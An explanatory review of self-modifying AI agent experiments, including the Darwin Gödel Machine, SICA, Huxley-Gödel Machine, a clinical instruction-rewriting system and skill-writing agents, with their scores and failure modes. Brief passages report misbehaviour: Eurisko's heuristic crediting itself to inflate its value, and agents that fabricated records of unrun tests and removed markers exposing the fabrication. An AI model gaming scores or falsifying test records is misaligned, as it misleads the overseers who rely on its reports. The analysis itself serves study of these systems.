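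Developers may still need to replace the judge, for example because the old tasks have become too easy. They can test a new judge on child versions whose true effects they know from long tests. For example, they could run the old and new judges several times on 300 such children, 250 of which are worse than their parents, and compare the average true effect of the children that each judge accepts. This comparison doesn't depend on the agent's opinion of its new judge, so a mistake in one judge doesn't automatically pass to the next.

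## What happened when AI agents rewrote themselves

Researchers have run several agents similar to the hypothetical repair agent, but most of the runs were short. One well-known run lasted 80 rounds, and two runs in which capability declined lasted only seven and five. Two older programs had already encountered the main problems.

### Eurisko and STOP

Douglas Lenat built Eurisko at Stanford around 1980. The program consisted of heuristics, or rules of thumb, each with a number that recorded how valuable it had been. Some heuristics created or edited other heuristics, so Eurisko could change the rules that governed its own improvement. Lenat found that one heuristic had gained a very high value by listing itself as a contributor to other heuristics' discoveries. By another account, Eurisko wrote a rule to delete every rule it had written, and that rule deleted itself first. Lenat had to notice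 such faults and restart the program.

Eric Zelikman and colleagues presented the Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP, in 2023. It starts with an *improver*, a short program that prompts a language model for better versions of another program and returns the best one. STOP then runs the improver on its own code and scores each new improver by how well the programs it improves perform. The language model's parameters never change. Average performance rose over a few rounds with GPT-4 but fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. The procedure was the same for all three models, so the difference must have come from the quality of their edits.

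### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Rong He's estimates for the Darwin Gödel Machine came from the system's public logs. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the system in full. Its first version was a deliberately simple coding agent with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or replacing whole files. Each version could edit any of its own Python code, but the language model, the test, the archive and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed. *Hyperagents* (2026), which presents a successor, adds that the procedure for writing each edit's instructions was also handmade and fixed.

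One round worked like this:

1. The system picked a parent from the archive. A high score made a version more likely to be picked, and having many working children made it less likely, but every version had some chance.
2. A model read the parent's test logs and proposed one new feature.
3. The parent added the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The child attempted 10 tasks. If it could still edit code, it attempted 50 more.
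5. Every working child entered the archive, whatever its score.

On SWE-bench, a child attempted another 140 tasks if it solved more than 40% of these 60 and ranked among the top two versions. On Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, the larger test had 50 tasks.

After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20% for the original. Its file tool could show selected lines and replace a single passage. The agent also made several attempts at each task and had a model choose the best one.

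The best Polyglot score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used in the search. On the full 225-task benchmark, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, or from 32 solved tasks to 69. If the starting and best agents again solved 7 and 19 of the original 50, they solved 25 and 50 of the other 175, or 14% and 29%. In that case, the gain was about 24 points on the tasks used for selection and 14 points on the rest. Overfitting and the winner's curse can explain the gap, but most of the improvement carried over to the other tasks.

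Other tests support this. The best version evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, nearly as much as the version evolved on Polyglot. The best version evolved on Polyglot gained less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% against the original's 20%. If both attempted 200 tasks, that 4.5-point difference is only about one standard deviation of the noise.

Zhang and colleagues also ran two restricted versions of the system. In one, the original agent made every edit, so gains in coding skill couldn't improve later edits. Scores rose early, but the gains soon tapered off. The other version kept no archive and always modified its newest working agent. A bad edit then made later improvement harder, and according to Rong He, this run never scored above 23.3%.

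The second comparison removed both the archive and selection by score, since every working child replaced its parent however well it performed. It shows what happens when an agent filters out only broken versions, but not how a single lineage that kept only higher-scoring versions would have done.

Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench version, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A rule that accepted only higher scores would have rejected both. One or both drops may have been test noise, but either way, an archive lets later rounds build on these versions.

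Edits in this system may have been poorly targeted. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) notes that earlier systems base each modification on one agent's attempt at one task, and proposes comparing several agents and tasks instead. This fits Rong He's finding that the failed task that prompted an edit had no visible influence on which tasks the edit fixed.

Zhang and colleagues report no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents. But according to *The Self-Modifying Agent Horizon*, a blog post on tianpan.co, some agents invented records of tests they hadn't run and removed markers that would have exposed the fabrication. Both actions could raise an agent's score without making it more capable.

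### SICA

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes a similar system called SICA, which raised its score from 17% to 53% on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified. It also improved on LiveCodeBench, another programming benchmark, and on artificial tasks. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) points out that in SICA the agent that edits the code is always the same one that takes the test.

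Zhang and colleagues describe SICA's method as hill climbing, because it builds on its best result so far instead of exploring weaker versions. According to tianpan.co, SICA began with an editor that overwrote whole files and soon replaced it with one that changed only selected passages. By the ninth round, it had added a tool for finding named functions and variables in large programs.

The Darwin Gödel Machine made nearly the same change to its own file tool. Both systems started with crude tools, so they had obvious faults to repair. Their large early gains therefore resemble the results of Rong He's experiment with planted errors more than those of his experiment with sound instructions. The gains provide little evidence of how often edits would help an agent that experts had already refined.

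SICA also stalled when other researchers ran it on SWE-bench Verified to compare it with their own system. It encountered repeated errors after using 45% of its computing budget. An agent that stops producing working new versions can't improve any further, but it hasn't lost capability, since its best version is still there.

### How well a score predicts later versions

Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent with a higher coding score would be better at modifying itself, since self-modification is a coding task. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) checked whether the scores earlier systems used to choose parents predicted how well those parents' descendants did.

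The scores predicted long-term success only weakly. Across two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot, the correlations ranged from 0.27 to 0.44. The scores therefore accounted for between 7% and 19% of the variation in long-term success (the square of the correlation).

As in Harris's model, a version can score well and still be a poor starting point for further edits. Dividing the repair agent's tangled code into clear modules, on the other hand, may not raise its score but may make later edits easier.

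The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore judges a version by its *clade*, which consists of that version and all its descendants. The system adds up every task they have attempted and calculates the share they solved. Suppose two versions have two children each, and all six agents attempt 60 tasks:

| | Own score | Children's scores | Score of the clade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 33 of 60 | 24 and 27 | 84 of 180 (47%) |
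| Version B | 28 of 60 | 34 and 37 | 99 of 180 (55%) |

A rule based on individual scores would select A over B as a parent, but B has the better clade score. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, clade scores correlated with long-term success at 0.78 and 0.63. Some of this advantage may come from lower noise, because a clade's score is based on many more attempts than a single version's.

The system chooses a clade by *Thompson sampling*. For each clade, it draws a random success rate from the range that is plausible given the clade's results, then picks the clade with the highest draw. A clade with few results has a wide range, so it is sometimes chosen even when its score isn't the highest. The method becomes less random as the budget runs out.

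The Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA test each new version on a batch of tasks straight away. The Huxley-Gödel Machine assigns one task at a time and gives more tasks to promising versions. It creates another version only when the number of completed tasks, raised to a fixed power of at most one, reaches the number of existing versions. If the power is one half, a system with 20 versions must have completed 400 tasks in total before it creates the 21st.

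At the end, the system picks a version using a cautious estimate of its success rate. If that estimate is the 5th percentile, a version that solved 3 of 3 tasks gets 47%, while one that solved 60 of 100 gets 52%. This protects against choosing a version that was just lucky on a short test.

On SWE-bench Verified, the best version scored 56.7%, compared with 53.3% and 50% for the two older systems, and the search used 2.38 times fewer processor hours. On a 60-task test, those scores would mean 34, 32 and 30 solved tasks, so noise alone could explain the order. The system had developed its best agent with GPT-5 mini. In a harder check with a different model, GPT-5, and different tasks, from SWE-bench Lite, that agent matched the best officially checked agents designed by people.

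Because the correlations are weak, a search that selects by score may spend many rounds on high-scoring versions whose descendants don't improve. This doesn't mean that selecting by score makes agents worse.

### Clinical instructions that got worse

In *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*, Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026) found that the performance of a system called Pythia declined within seven rounds. Pythia reads a patient's medical note and decides whether it mentions a symptom. The model, Llama 3.1 70B, stayed fixed, and only its written instructions changed, starting from just the name of the symptom.

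In each round, Pythia applied its instructions to 200 development notes, then made further model calls to explain its mistakes and rewrite the instructions. If the new instructions scored lower than the previous ones, Pythia restored the previous ones and gave the model the failed attempt as an example of what to avoid. A separate set of 200 notes was reserved for testing.

The score was *F1*, which combines the share of true cases that the system finds (its *sensitivity*) with the share of flagged notes that are true cases. It is 1 for perfect results and 0 if the system finds no true cases. On the fresh notes, F1 was lower in the last round than in the first for all three symptoms:

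| Symptom | Share of notes | F1 in round 1 | F1 in round 7 | Highest F1 in any round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.76 (round 6) |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.72 (round 1) |
| Brain fog after COVID-19 | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.44 (round 2) |

For brain fog, sensitivity swung between 0% and 100%. When rewrites made the system more cautious, it missed cases, and correcting this produced false alarms. In rounds 3 and 6, it found no cases but was still at least 95% accurate, because only six of the 200 notes were true cases and a system that always answers "no" would be right 97% of the time.

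Six cases are also far too few to guide a rewrite. Each case changes sensitivity by 17 percentage points, so the system was reacting largely to quirks in a few notes.

The size of the decline depends on where the run stopped. The best score for shortness of breath came in round 6, just before the fall to 0.41. If the run had ended one round earlier, it would have shown a slight gain. The last column also shows that some later rewrites did no harm.

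Cagan and colleagues tried two remedies. One was a *guiding agent* that monitored the scores and ordered a change of direction whenever they failed to improve. For brain fog, this raised F1 on the development notes to 0.47 but produced an F1 of zero on the fresh ones, clearly overfitting. The other was a *selector agent* that picked the version with the best development score after all seven rounds, which was the round 1 version for every symptom.

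The selector prevented the decline, as an archive should, but six rounds of rewriting contributed nothing to the instructions it chose. For brain fog, round 2 had produced better instructions, but the selector couldn't identify them from the development notes. The chosen version scored about four times as high as an expert-compiled list of terms, but that list had flagged every note.

### Skills whose influence outlasts them

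*When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that writes advice for itself. After each round of tasks, the agent turns its records into short written *skills*, such as how to resolve a conflict between two versions of a file. It adds these to a pool that it reads in later rounds. The underlying model, Hy3, doesn't change.

The agent worked on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, with three attempts at each, for five rounds. Under one arrangement, every new skill entered the pool. Under the other, a skill had to pass a *gate*:

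1. A program checked its format.
2. The agent attempted 14 separate tasks with and without the skill, and the gate rejected the skill if it lowered the score.
3. A language model looked for false claims, contradictions and unsafe advice.
4. The gate then built up a set of approved skills one by one, adding a skill only if it improved the score of the whole set.

The fourth check matters because two skills that are harmless alone may give conflicting advice.

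| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score without a gate | 48% | 60% | 62% | 52% | 50% |
| Skills in the pool | 35 | 68 | 105 | 141 | 179 |
| Score with a gate | 52% | 58% | 62% | 68% | 72% |
| Skills in the pool | 5 | 15 | 25 | 30 | 37 |

The agent started at 46%, with only three general skills written by people. Without a gate, it lost most of what it later gained and ended slightly above that score.

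Shang and colleagues then deleted the eight skills they had identified as the original sources of harm. The score had fallen by 12.3 points since round 3, and the deletion restored only 1.7. The agent had read the faulty skills while writing later ones, so the faults survived in the later skills. In one case, a bad skill from round 3 about file conflicts had led to two more in round 4, and the agent kept failing related tasks after the original was deleted. Deleting all the skills that descended from the original eight as well restored 6.7 points in total.

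This is the kind of inheritance that Yudkowsky compared to prions. It also resembles Muller's ratchet, because removing a visible fault doesn't bring back the undamaged version. Shang and colleagues could have restored the round 3 pool exactly, along with its expected score, if they had saved all of it, so they go too far in calling the damage irreversible. But developers can't easily keep the good skills from rounds 4 and 5 while removing every trace of the bad ones.

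The evidence for the decline is suggestive but limited. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that the confidence intervals are about 30 points wide and overlap, but argue that chance couldn't produce such different trajectories. If the agent's capability had been the same in all five rounds, the 120 possible orders of its scores would be equally likely. In 14 of them, or about 12%, the scores rise to a peak in round 2, 3 or 4 and then drop steadily. A steady rise through all five rounds, as happened with the gate, would occur less than 1% of the time. The size of the changes adds some evidence, but the evidence for improvement with a gate is stronger than that for decline without one.

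All these scores also come from the tasks that the agent was writing skills about. On 200 different tasks, which asked for single commands, the agent scored 57.5% with the three original skills, 65.5% with the 179 ungated skills and 69% with the 37 gated ones. The ungated skills therefore still helped on new tasks. But the 200 tasks were short, and the decline on Terminal-Bench was steepest on the hardest tasks, so the damage may appear mainly in longer work.

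### Comparing the runs

The results differ partly because the runs tested and kept changes in different ways:

| Run | Rounds | Tasks behind each decision | What was kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench | 80 | 10, 60 or 200 | Every working version | 20% to 50% |
| The same without an archive | 80 | Only a check that it works | The newest working version | Never above 23.3% |
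| Brain fog instructions | 7 | 200 notes, about 6 with the symptom | The new version, or the previous one if the score fell | F1 of 0.25, then 0.44, then 0.09 |
| Skills without a gate | 5 | None | Every skill | 46% to 62%, then 50% |
| Skills with a gate | 5 | 14 | Skills that passed | 46% to 72% |

A harmful change does more damage when the agent has to use it. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved even though about seven in ten of its attempts produced a broken or worse agent, by estimates from Rong He's analysis. The archive kept the worse agents that still worked, but the system could ignore them. In the skills experiment, only eight of 179 skills, or about 4%, were identified as sources of harm, but the agent read all of them on every task.

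Test noise mattered most for the clinical instructions, where each rewrite depended on a handful of notes. The skill gate also relied on a short test. When it compared sets of skills, each score averaged three attempts at 14 tasks, so one attempt could change the score by 2.4 points. This kind of test can catch a skill that makes the agent fail several tasks, but it will often miss a skill that lowers the score by only a point or two. Removing the gate's trial runs lowered the final score from 72% to 62%, which suggests that a few very bad skills caused most of the harm.

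The gate probably also rejected many harmless skills, since the agent gathered only 37 with it, compared with 179 without it. In round 2, the gated agent was still 2 points behind.

Every system that tested its changes also reused its tasks from round to round. The worst result of this reuse was in the brain fog run with a guiding agent, which had an F1 of 0.47 on the development notes and zero on fresh ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine lost about two fifths of its measured Polyglot gain on tasks outside the search. Its tasks were more varied, and it could improve on them by getting better at editing files in general, while Pythia could improve on six cases by describing those six patients.

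### What the fixed model protects

The language model stayed fixed in all these runs. *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise rewrites only the instructions around a model and keeps the model and the evaluator unchanged. *Self-Harness* (2026) does the same for a wider set of components, and uses a rule to reject edits that make the new version worse. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all of them study improvement against a fixed outside evaluator.

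Keeping the model fixed limited the damage in three of the runs above. When Pythia's instructions became useless, going back to the first version restored its ability, because the Llama model had not changed. Deleting every skill would have returned the skill-writing agent to about 46%. An edit that broke the Darwin Gödel Machine's code produced a child that failed its first ten tasks, but the model could still write code as well as before on the next attempt. None of these agents could suffer model collapse, because none trained a model on its own outputs.

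Keeping a model's parameters fixed protects only what the model can do by itself. The model can still make the same kind of mistake in every round. The skill-writing agent lost most of its gains, and STOP's weaker models, whose parameters never changed, made their improvers worse.

The underlying model limits how much an agent can improve. When Zhang and colleagues gave their best agent a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, while the original agent with that model solved only 19%. With o3-mini, the gain was much smaller, from 23% to 33%. *RRSI* (2026) says that the best surrounding code is tied to a specific model, so developers have to repeat the work with each new release. The o3-mini result partly supports this, since only some of the improvement carried over.

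Some newer systems also change parts that used to be fixed. Hyperagents can modify the procedure that proposes modifications. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, described in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, evolves a reviewer together with the coding agent. The reviewer gives an early opinion on each Polyglot task, but the benchmark's own tests still run afterward and can reveal if the reviewer gets worse.

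### How much a short run can reveal

Five or seven rounds are enough to detect a large loss, such as the fall in Pythia's F1, but not a gradual decline that shows up only after dozens of accepted changes.

Versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine form a branching tree, so 80 rounds don't produce 80 accepted changes in a row. The best version descends from only some of the others. Small losses accumulate along a line of descent, so a version's number of ancestors matters more than the number of rounds.

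Short runs say little about rare failures either. Suppose an edit occasionally weakens an agent's judge, and developers have seen no such edit so far. The highest rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, depends on the length of the run:

| Rounds without a failure | Highest plausible rate per round | Failures expected in 1,000 rounds at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 451 |
| 7 | 35% | 348 |
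| 80 | 3.7% | 37 |

The Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks to run 80 rounds on SWE-bench, so 1,000 rounds at the same speed would take nearly six months. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether its agents would keep improving in a longer run.

Some newer systems run for even fewer rounds. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that after only two rounds of Recursive Harness Self-Improvement, a Claude model at a lower effort setting outperformed the same model at its highest setting. The system compares each version only with the previous one, so it could miss small losses that build up over a much longer run.
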